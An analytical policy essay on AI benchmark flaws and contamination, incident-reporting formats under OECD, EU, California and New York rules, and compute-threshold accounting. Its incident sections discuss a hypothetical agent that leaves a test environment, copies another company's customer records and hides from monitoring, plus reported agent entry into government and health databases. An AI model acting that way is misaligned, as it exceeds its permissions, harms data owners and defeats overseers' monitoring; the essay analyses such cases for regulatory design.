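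In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. Some of the automated tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. In one case, a correct solution could fail because it lacked a function called "get_annotation".

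Some of the answers had also appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI used one model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks. Gemini did so in one case when given only the task's ID number. A higher score could therefore mean that a model was better at programming or that its training data included more of the test.

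OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best model score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

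If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks were sound, but the best model passed 80.3%, so at least a tenth of all the tasks were broken ones that it passed. Some checks were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. Others were too strict, but a model might still have guessed what they required. Faults can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and adding a fixed number of points won't correct a score.

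OpenAI competes on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones the industry uses. But its evidence includes contamination of its own models, and it publicly reversed its advice. Its findings are good reason to doubt small score differences on either test, though a jump from 23.3% to 80.3% probably still reflects some real progress.

The network effect can keep a faulty test in use. A company that drops the test alone can no longer compare its model with its rivals', so it may keep reporting scores it knows are unreliable. OpenAI was able to drop the test partly because other companies pay attention to what it reports. It also asked them to do the same, which is how a group would move from one standard to another.

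### Revising tests and keeping them secret

Supporters of common tests can reply that the tests' owners could replace bad questions and keep new ones secret. This would solve part of the problem. ARC Prize bases its main scores on games it does not publish in full. OpenAI favours privately written tests with trained human graders, though it admits that such tests take a lot of resources. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their methods openly but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons.

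A test becomes harder to keep secret as more organisations share it. If each holder has a 2% chance per year of leaking the questions, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 18% with ten holders and 64% with fifty. Each new adopter then makes the test slightly less useful to the others, which is the opposite of a network effect. Secrecy can also hide mistakes, because outsiders can't examine the test for faults as they could a public one. Its users have to trust the owner or appoint someone to check it.

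Revising a test has a drawback too, because new questions make new scores hard to compare with old ones unless testers run the older models again. Rerunning them is cheap for a short test, but ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's best Standard run alone.

It would be better for authorities to agree on the settings, scoring rules and level of difficulty, while each writes its own secret questions. A leak or a mistake in one authority's questions would then affect only that authority's test. Results would be less precisely comparable, so authorities would need to run their tests on some of the same models to check that the tests were equally hard. The loss of precision seems worth accepting for tests that could keep a dangerous model off the market.

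### The duty to be tested

Companies often accept voluntary tests, but usually on terms that limit how much a bad result can hurt them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR still considers the arrangement a step forward, but warns the public not to treat it as robust formal oversight.

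A company might volunteer for a test if it can keep a bad result private and release the model anyway, but refuse a binding test that could delay the release. Suppose a test costs 1, a good result wins customers worth 3, and the developer expects a 20% chance of a bad result. With the voluntary test, it expects to gain 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. If a bad result under the binding test causes a delay that costs 20, its expected return is 1.4 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.6.

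Wider adoption could reduce that loss, because customers may become suspicious of a developer that hasn't taken a test all its rivals have passed. In the example, the developer would volunteer only if it would lose more than 2.6 in business by staying untested. A developer with a 50% chance of failing would expect to lose 9.5 by taking the binding test, so customers would have to withdraw much more business to make it volunteer. The developers whose models most need testing are therefore the most likely to decline it.

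Governments can close this gap. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for AI. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds that the body's standards would be only suggestions if compliance were voluntary. It would model the body on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and can have countries that ignore them blacklisted in financial markets. The argument for enforcement holds for a duty to act on bad test results, but not for shared methods and software, which companies have reason to use without a penalty.

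State laws in the United States can affect whether AI developers must have their models tested and how much testing costs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This disclosure helps customers and regulators notice which developers avoid outside scrutiny. A law that required an audit would make testing a condition of doing business. If states such as California and Illinois each required an audit by their own approved auditors, a developer might have to pay for a separate audit in each state unless the states accepted each other's auditors.

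Mutual recognition saves developers nothing unless at least two authorities require a test. Until several governments require tests, companies will therefore have little reason to lobby them to accept one another's results, however good the common methods are.

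## Incident-reporting formats and shared incident data

A developer whose AI agent breaks into another company's computers may soon have to report the incident to authorities in the European Union, California and New York, each with its own form and deadline. A common format would save some of this work and let researchers combine reports from different places. But filling in forms is a small part of the burden of reporting. A report can also lead to lawsuits and bad publicity or reveal secrets, while most of the benefit goes to other developers, who learn from the incident.

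A common format for incident reports can spread where a duty to report would not. Developers have more reason to contribute reports to a shared pool if only contributors can read it.

### The OECD's common format

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a 29-field reporting format for the OECD. They started from 88 fields in four existing schemes, including an OECD portal for product recalls and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 to fill gaps.

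Only seven fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Optional fields include the industry, the people affected, the system's autonomy, and any action the developer has taken. Anyone can fill in the form, including a user or a victim.

Many fields on the form have a fixed set of answers. Severity, for example, runs from "hazard" through "incident" to "disaster". A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm, so the form also works for near misses. Fixed answers make reports easy to combine. If 200 reports used them to record how much autonomy the AI system had, an analyst could count the answers in minutes, but with free text someone would have to read all 200 reports.

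The short mandatory list makes reporting easier, but it leaves out the date, the country, the name of the system and the company that developed it. Two people could report the same failure without these details, and the failure might be counted twice in the pool. An authority that wants to warn other developers would need at least the date and the name of the system, and the framework allows authorities to make more fields mandatory.

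Other formats collect different information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's form identifies the product by details such as its serial number and software version, while a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls for technical documentation. The Commission also asks when an incident ended but does not define the end, which could be when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

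Sidhu and colleagues attribute the variation to disagreement about what reports are for. A regulator that only wants to know which cases to investigate needs much less detail than a researcher looking for causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise puts the policy goal first in its list of seven design dimensions.

There is some movement towards a common format. In draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) said that the EU seeks to align its incident monitoring with the OECD framework wherever possible. Perset and colleagues recommend that countries agree on a format before they set up their own schemes, because changing the schemes later would be costly.

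### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the deadlines. It is the safety chapter of the code that most major AI companies have agreed to follow. California's rules are in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

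| | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breach | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition as California |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days | 72 hours |
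| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | The code does not require publication | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

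A critical safety incident takes one of four forms:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
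3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. The European definition also depends mostly on actual harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, but the harm can be much less serious.

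The reporting periods also start at different moments. The EU's starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and California's when the company discovers the incident. New York's can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls New York's 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's.

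### One breach under all four sets of rules

Suppose a developer sells a model in all three places. On 1 March 2027 an agent running on the model leaves a security test and copies customer records from another company. The developer finds out on 22 March. Nobody is physically hurt.

Anyone who knows about the breach can report it in the OECD's format. It would probably count as an incident, because the theft of personal records would violate privacy law in many countries. Under the EU's code, the developer has until 27 March to report it if it is a serious cybersecurity breach. California and New York seem not to require a report, because the agent didn't touch the model's weights, injure anyone or cause catastrophic damage, and there is no sign that it deceived its developer.

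If the agent also hid its actions from the developer's monitoring software, the exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to provoke deception. If the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, reports are due in New York on 25 March, in the EU on 27 March and in California on 6 April.

The entry of OpenAI's agents into US federal portals and Australia's Medicare database resembles the first version of this example. Unauthorised entry alone doesn't meet the definition that California and New York share. The two states' incident-reporting rules also don't require a developer to tell the owner of the database, though privacy or data-breach laws may.

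If the developer in the example had to fill in all four forms, much of the information would overlap. The table compares the OECD's mandatory fields with the EU's initial report and the two states' forms.

| Information | OECD | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supporting material | Yes | Yes | No | No |
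| Why the incident qualifies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it involved internal use of the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Required by this form alone | Title, AI system's link to the incident, submitter, severity | Model, developer's response, advice to authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

The separate forms require 22 answers but only 13 different pieces of information. A common format would save nine answers, which is little compared with the work of investigating the breach and taking legal advice. The people who read the reports would gain more, because California and New York ask for "a short and plain statement" of the incident, and two developers could describe the same kind of failure so differently that no database would match their reports.

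A common format also doesn't settle what counts as one incident. The EU's code lets a company cover several similar incidents in one report. If one developer reports 50 similar breaches together and another reports 50 separately, counting reports will make the second, more open developer look 50 times worse. A field for the number of events covered would solve this.

The EU's code handles missing information well. A developer can report the basic facts first and analyze the causes later. Requiring the cause in the first report would encourage guesses or delay. While the incident is unresolved, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

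### What other developers learn, and when

In the example, the authorities would hear about the breach within weeks, but other developers might not hear about it until 2028.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The breach occurs |
| 22 March | The developer discovers it |
| 25 March to 6 April | Reports reach New York, the EU and California |
| 24 April | The first EU update is due if the breach is unresolved |
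| From January 2028 | California and New York produce annual summaries that may include it |

The annual summaries contain only anonymised and combined information. California's Office of Emergency Services sends its summary to the legislature and the governor. It can also pass on individual reports, but according to CalMatters (2025), these may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets. The laws don't require the authorities to warn other developers.

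A developer could issue an early warning without revealing how its agent got out. The developer could report that the agent had left a test environment and that monitoring had missed it for three weeks, and advise other developers to check their own test environments and past records. In OpenAI's case, such a warning could have prompted other developers to check whether their agents had also entered government or health systems.

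Suppose five other developers each run a similar test once a month, and each test has a 2% chance of the same failure. If they hear nothing for nine months, they run 45 tests, and the chance of at least one more failure is about 60%. If a warning reaches them after one month and they fix the problem, the chance is about 10%.

Public databases currently fill little of this gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they contain only incidents that are already public or were reported voluntarily. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely heavily on news articles. Such databases may list a chatbot's insults to customers within days but never list a breach during an internal test.

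A shared pool can also reveal patterns that no single developer would notice. If a certain failure happens to each of eight developers once every two years, one developer would take six years on average to see three cases. A pool that received every case would have three in nine months, and one that received only half of them would take 18 months.

### Public and members-only pools

Suppose twelve developers each have one serious incident a year. Reporting an incident costs the developer $3 million in legal risk, embarrassment and lost secrecy, but saves each of the other eleven $0.5 million by helping them avoid the same failure. Each report therefore saves the others $5.5 million in total, and if all twelve reported, each would have a net gain of $2.5 million a year.

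A developer that reports nothing can still read everything in a public pool, so the pool's reserved share, the part of the benefit that outsiders miss, is zero. Outsiders can't read any of the reports in a members-only pool. Confidentiality may also make reporting cheaper, so the last column of the table assumes a cost of $1 million.

| Other developers reporting | Net gain, public pool | Net gain, members-only pool | Net gain, members-only pool with lower cost |
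|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$3 million | −$3 million | −$1 million |
| 3 | −$3 million | −$1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 7 | −$3 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 11 | −$3 million | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |

Nobody reports voluntarily to the public pool. The members-only pool becomes worth joining once seven others have joined, or three if confidentiality lowers the cost. A few large developers could therefore start one if each expected the others to stay.

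But a pool can exclude non-members more easily than members who report nothing. A developer could join, read everyone else's reports and hide its own incident. Suppose the other members expel anyone they catch doing this, and the expulsion lasts a year. The expelled developer would lose access to eleven developers' reports, at a cost of $5.5 million. Hiding an incident would then save money unless the chance of being caught were above about 18% if reporting costs $1 million, or about 55% if it costs $3 million. Members might well learn of an attack on an outside company, but they would probably not learn of a near miss inside a rival's laboratory.

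Developers also miss some of their own incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A pool could therefore require members to demonstrate a working way to detect incidents. Outside auditors could check this more easily than whether a member had reported everything.

A members-only pool prevents customers, independent researchers and victims from seeing what went wrong. Large developers could also use it to keep useful safety information from smaller competitors. But some details are too dangerous to publish. For example, the OECD format has an optional field for steps to reproduce an incident, which would help other developers but could also help attackers.

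Delaying publication could balance these concerns. Members and regulators would get the full report at once, and the public would get a version without dangerous details after, say, 90 days. If a report's value to other developers halved in that time, the reserved share would be 0.5. In the example with the lower reporting cost, joining would then be worthwhile once five others belonged, compared with three in a fully closed pool. Needing two more founding members seems reasonable in exchange for some public oversight.

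### Software flaws, aviation and shared emergency channels

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes two precedents for AI incident databases: the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system for software flaws, and the aviation incident databases that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA maintain.

The CVE system gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, so that a software company, a maker of security tools and a customer can all refer to the same flaw. The identifiers have a strong network effect. A toolmaker that used its own numbers would have to translate every warning, and this work would grow as more organisations used CVE identifiers. The records are public, so a company that never reports a flaw can still read about the flaws that others report.

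The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system works partly because a software company doesn't control all the information about its product. Outside researchers look for flaws and have their own reasons to report them, such as professional credit. They could do the same for released AI models, but they can't report a breach in an internal test they don't know about. An AI version of CVE would therefore be better at naming known problems than at uncovering hidden ones.

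Aviation depends more on reports from the people involved. Its databases cover near misses as well as accidents. Pilots and others can report confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The FAA, which does have that power, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their unintentional violations. This protection benefits a pilot who reports even if no one else does, and it doesn't require keeping the reports from the public.

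Confidential systems still miss incidents. People who have broken no rule, or who expect nobody to notice, have less to gain from reporting. Counts of voluntary reports therefore can't show how often a problem occurs, and a rise may only mean that people trust the system more. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) attributes under-reporting of AI incidents in critical infrastructure to weaknesses in existing databases, including voluntary participation.

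Lawmakers could offer AI developers a similar bargain, such as lower penalties for honest mistakes that they report quickly. The EU has taken a small step in this direction. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm doubts this will hold in practice. The protection would have to be narrow, so that a developer couldn't escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it.

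*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) looks at industries where a failure can spread from one organisation to many. In the United States, designated agencies connect the owners and operators of critical infrastructure through permanent information-sharing channels. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, states must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time.

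Mengesha expects companies to free ride on such arrangements for AI and proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or qualify for government contracts. These rewards, like aviation's protection from penalties, would not depend on how many others took part. But a company could write a good plan and still hide an incident, so the registry would not replace a duty to report.

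### How far a legal duty can go

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. If reporting an incident would cost a company $3 million and it saw a 50% chance of being caught for not reporting, its expected first fine would be at most $0.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. Keeping reports confidential may improve compliance more than moderately raising the fine, because it reduces the cost of reporting.

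All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations have to report incidents, but the fine applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A new company with an advanced model and few sales would have to report but wouldn't face this fine.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that the EU extend its reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. This would reveal problems that look trivial one at a time. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that more reports could overburden companies and regulators, especially if someone has to read each one. They also note that AI still has no widely used system for tracking near misses. Requiring a full report on serious incidents and a few fixed-answer questions on minor ones would keep most of the benefit at a much lower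 cost.

Regulators would also have to share the reports they receive. California's law lets the state send reports to its legislature, its governor, appropriate state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. New York's office can share reports with other governmental entities at its discretion, and the reports stay exempt from public-records requests. A regulator that joins an exchange of reports gets other regulators' reports in addition to those from its own developers. If the exchange is closed to regulators that don't contribute, it has a network effect among states, even though no company would have joined it voluntarily.

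Both states could also accept a federal report in place of their own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy at the same time, which adds almost no burden for the developer and keeps the state's records complete. The laws do not allow this for reports under EU rules, so a developer that has already told the EU AI Office about a breach must still report it separately to any state that requires it.

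## Reporting of computing power

Unlike an incident report, which reaches a regulator after something has gone wrong, a report on computing power, or compute, can arrive before the model exists, because a developer has to plan a large training run and reserve chips for it. Regulators use the compute figure as a first guess at which models might be dangerous.

Companies and states could adopt a common way of counting compute with little enforcement, because it costs little and makes their figures comparable. Getting them to publish those figures is harder, because publishing may give away their plans and they can read others' figures without publishing their own.

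### Who reports what to whom

In the EU, developers report how many operations (arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) they use to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate this number before a large training run begins. If it expects training to take more than 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.

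In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for developers training models with more than 10^26 operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' size and location to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

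A regulator can use a list of large computing clusters to identify who could train a model above a computing threshold, but not who has done so. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum peak speed, running at 40% of it, would reach 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29.

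Many developers rent their chips, so a regulator may also want to know who the customers are. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that cloud companies could identify their largest customers, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. They doubt that current EU law allows regulators to demand this, and expect cloud companies to resist in order to protect client confidentiality. A cloud company might also lose customers if it reported them and its rivals didn't.

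### One training run, several totals

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a developer uses 25,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that on average. The total is 25,000 × 8.64 million × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8.64 × 10^25 operations.

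The second method estimates the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a common type of large language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a short piece of text). A model with 480 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 480 billion × 30 trillion = 8.64 × 10^25 operations. In practice, the two methods' results wouldn't match so exactly. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them could indicate a mistake or a false figure.

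This total covers only the initial training. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a separate reward model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. Another AI model also generated some of the original training text, known as synthetic data. Suppose that model was the same size and generated 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept only the best trillion. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so producing the synthetic data took 2 × 480 billion × 10 trillion = 0.96 × 10^25 operations.

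| Stage | Operations (× 10^25) | Running total (× 10^25) | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 8.64 | 8.64 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 8.70 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.20 | 9.90 | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data | 0.96 | 10.86 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the reward model | 0.20 | 11.06 | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

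California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26, which is 10 in the table's units. The model falls just short of it if synthetic data doesn't count. It passes if a regulator counts all the synthetic text the developer generated, as the EU does, including the nine trillion tokens the developer threw away. If a regulator counted only the trillion tokens the developer kept, the total would be 9.996, still just below the threshold.

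Reinforcement learning could also decide the matter. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for the R1 model after initial training. With the same share, the developer in the example would reach 10.8 before counting synthetic data.

Even a shared rule leaves some uncertainty. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 1.1 × 10^26 operations may have used anything from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^26. This matters mainly for models near a threshold, which could fall on either side of it.

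### EU, California and New York law in late 2026

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| What counts | In general, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Same as California |
| Must the developer report the figure? | Yes, to two significant figures and with the method | No | No |
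| Status | Fines possible since August 2026 | In force | From January 2027 |

In California and New York, the compute threshold determines which developers the law covers, but developers don't have to report how much compute they used. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to file their names, addresses, owners and contacts. It also lets the responsible office ask for more information, so New York could add a compute figure to the filing without passing another law.

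The American rules barely address companies that fine-tune someone else's model. California's definition of a frontier model, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes the compute from the original training run. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. The law therefore seems not to cover a small company that adds a little fine-tuning to another developer's model.

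The EU's exceptions leave a different gap. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, a developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model. If the model in the example were distilled into one with 60 billion parameters, the smaller model might train on 20 trillion tokens, including one trillion generated by the larger model. Training the smaller model would take 0.72 × 10^25 operations and generating the text 0.096 × 10^25, for a total of 0.816 × 10^25, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. A developer that sold only the smaller model might therefore sell much of the larger model's ability without passing the threshold. In California and New York, the same developer would be covered if its larger model passed the state's threshold, even if it sold only the smaller one. Erben and colleagues warn that every counting rule gives developers a reason to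 design around it.

Governments also disagree about the EU's threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. In April it had still not committed to a change, though tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising it to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would give all three places the same number, but the developer in the example could still be above the threshold in the EU and below it in California.

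### Who gains from a common counting method

A common method of counting computing power lets regulators compare developers. If one company includes the computing power used for reinforcement learning and another doesn't, a regulator might look first at the wrong model. Each additional regulator that adopts the method makes the others' records easier to use, though any regulator could impose a method on its own developers without waiting for the rest.

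A shared standard for counting computing power would save a company under several regimes some duplicate work, but probably not much, since the company can calculate several totals from the same records. It gains more from knowing whether a law applies to its model. If it has to guess whether California counts synthetic data, it may have to prepare for both possibilities.

States that want to check each other's declarations have the most to gain from a common reporting standard. A state can't tell whether its rival has broken a limit unless both agree on what counts towards it.

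Wording from California's law has already spread to New York. New York's original law covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York adopted it voluntarily. Its legislators may have wanted to spare companies a second set of rules, or to end an argument with the governor.

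The EU's method could spread further largely without network effects. A developer that passes 10^26 operations has already passed the EU's threshold of 10^25, so if it sells the model in the EU, it already has to calculate a total under the EU's rules. California and New York could ask for the same figure at almost no extra cost to the company.

The method is still only guidance, however. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission has not yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write a standard for general-purpose models. Erben and colleagues add that no standard method covers every kind of model and training.

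### When a state would reveal its figures

Suppose two rival states each know how much compute their own developers use. A state gains v from seeing its rival's data and loses r from revealing its own, perhaps because the data would show the rival how far ahead or behind it is. Each state's payoff therefore depends on both states' choices.

| | Rival discloses | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | v − r | −r |
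| Withhold | v | 0 |

If v is greater than r, the two states face a prisoners' dilemma. Both would gain if both disclosed, but each loses r by disclosing, whatever its rival does. Publishing a common format doesn't change this.

Suppose the states agree that neither sees any data unless both hand over their own. A state that takes part gets v − r if its rival does too, and nothing otherwise. With v = 4 and r = 3, each gains 1 if both take part. This reciprocity condition creates the gain because a state that withholds its own data can't see its rival's.

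A common counting method can still help by making the data more useful. If incompatible figures were worth only 2 to each state, exchanging them would leave each one worse off by 1. A common method that raised the value to 4 would make the exchange worthwhile, though it wouldn't give either state a reason to disclose first and hope the other followed.

States are unlikely to hand over their data at the same moment, so one could read the other's figures and then send nothing. It would gain v, the value of those figures, once, and then nothing more after the rival broke off the exchange. A state that keeps exchanging gains v − r each round, where r is its loss from revealing its own figures. Let δ be how much a state values the next round compared with the present one. Continuing to exchange is worth (v − r)/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least v only if δ is at least r/v. With v = 4 and r =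 3, a state must value the next round at 75% or more of the present one. More frequent exchanges make this condition easier to meet, because the next round comes sooner.

A state could also send false figures. If false data is worthless and the receiving state believes there is a 25% chance that the data is false, its expected value from the exchange falls to 0.75 × 4 − 3 = 0.

An exchange of computing-power reports among many states can have the same network effect as a members-only pool of incident reports, because each new member gives outsiders more reason to join. A state far ahead of the others may still refuse to join, because it has more to keep secret and would learn less from the other members' reports.

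### Arms-control exchanges and treaty proposals

Nuclear arms control broadly fits this account. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required them to exchange data on their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its data the next month. Both countries still had the reporting format, but they no longer used it to exchange data. In May the United States published its overall totals anyway, perhaps because they revealed little.

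In an earlier case, the United States shared data without the condition. Russia stopped implementing the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, but the United States kept sending Russia its data until 2011. Russia had still not resumed implementing the treaty by then, and the United States cut it off while continuing to share data with the other members.

Computing power is harder to check than missiles, which satellites and inspectors can count. Outsiders may be able to spot a data centre, but they can't see how many operations were used to train a particular model. Location checks built into chips might show where the hardware is, though not what it has been used for. Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification is unlikely to be feasible without new laws or international agreements.

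Proposals for a compute treaty also differ on the threshold for regulation, which Scholefield and colleagues found ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The lowest threshold is a hundredth of what the Commission considers typical for a model with one billion parameters, and a cluster of the size specified in California's vetoed bill could reach it in 25 seconds. If states exchanged data on every run above that threshold, they would have far too many to check.

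How to count computing power would become a political question under such a treaty. One proposal would ban any model above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If a developer used 2.3 × 10^25 for initial training and another 0.4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model would be banned only if the reinforcement learning counted. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether to count compute used after initial training. The treaty's members would benefit from settling this before any of them has a model near the limit.

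The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would go well beyond an exchange of data. It would require audits above a compute threshold and give a network of AI safety institutes the power to pause development. A state might accept the exchange but refuse the rest, because it would have to weigh the harm of a pause as well as the harm of revealing its figures.

### After the American repeal

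One of the three checks for other causes of adoption is whether companies keep to a standard after the mandate ends. The end of the 2023 order is an imperfect test of this, because the order required companies to report to the government and not to the public. A company could have continued or stopped reporting without outsiders noticing.

Developers' publications show little sign of a lasting habit of disclosure. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, seven months before the order. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that, among companies with new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. DeepSeek is Chinese, so the American order can't explain its openness. It may have wanted credit from researchers or attention for its low costs, both of which would be stand-alone benefits.

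The order lasted less than 15 months, and few if any models passed 10^26 operations in that time. Only about seven months passed between its repeal and the start of the EU's notification duty in August 2025, so American companies that report their compute now may be doing so because European law requires it. The evidence is too limited to prove that voluntary reporting fails, but it gives no reason to expect that companies will keep reporting after a mandate ends because a format exists.

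If a developer does not disclose how much computing power it used to train a model, outsiders have to estimate it. For a closed model of 2026, they can start from the size of the developer's cluster or work backwards from the model's test scores. Suppose they know that the cluster had a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, but not how long training took or how efficiently the chips ran. If training lasted 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% of peak speed, the total lies between about 1.6 × 10^26 and 5.2 × 10^26 operations. Even the low end is above all three legal thresholds. The estimate is much less useful for comparing rivals, because the high end is more than three times the low end, and training compute for notable models grew only four- or fivefold per year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues.

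### Compute as a guide to capability

Critics of compute reporting argue that the reported figures are becoming less informative. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. A regulator who judged risk by training compute would therefore have ranked GPT-4.5 as the greater concern.

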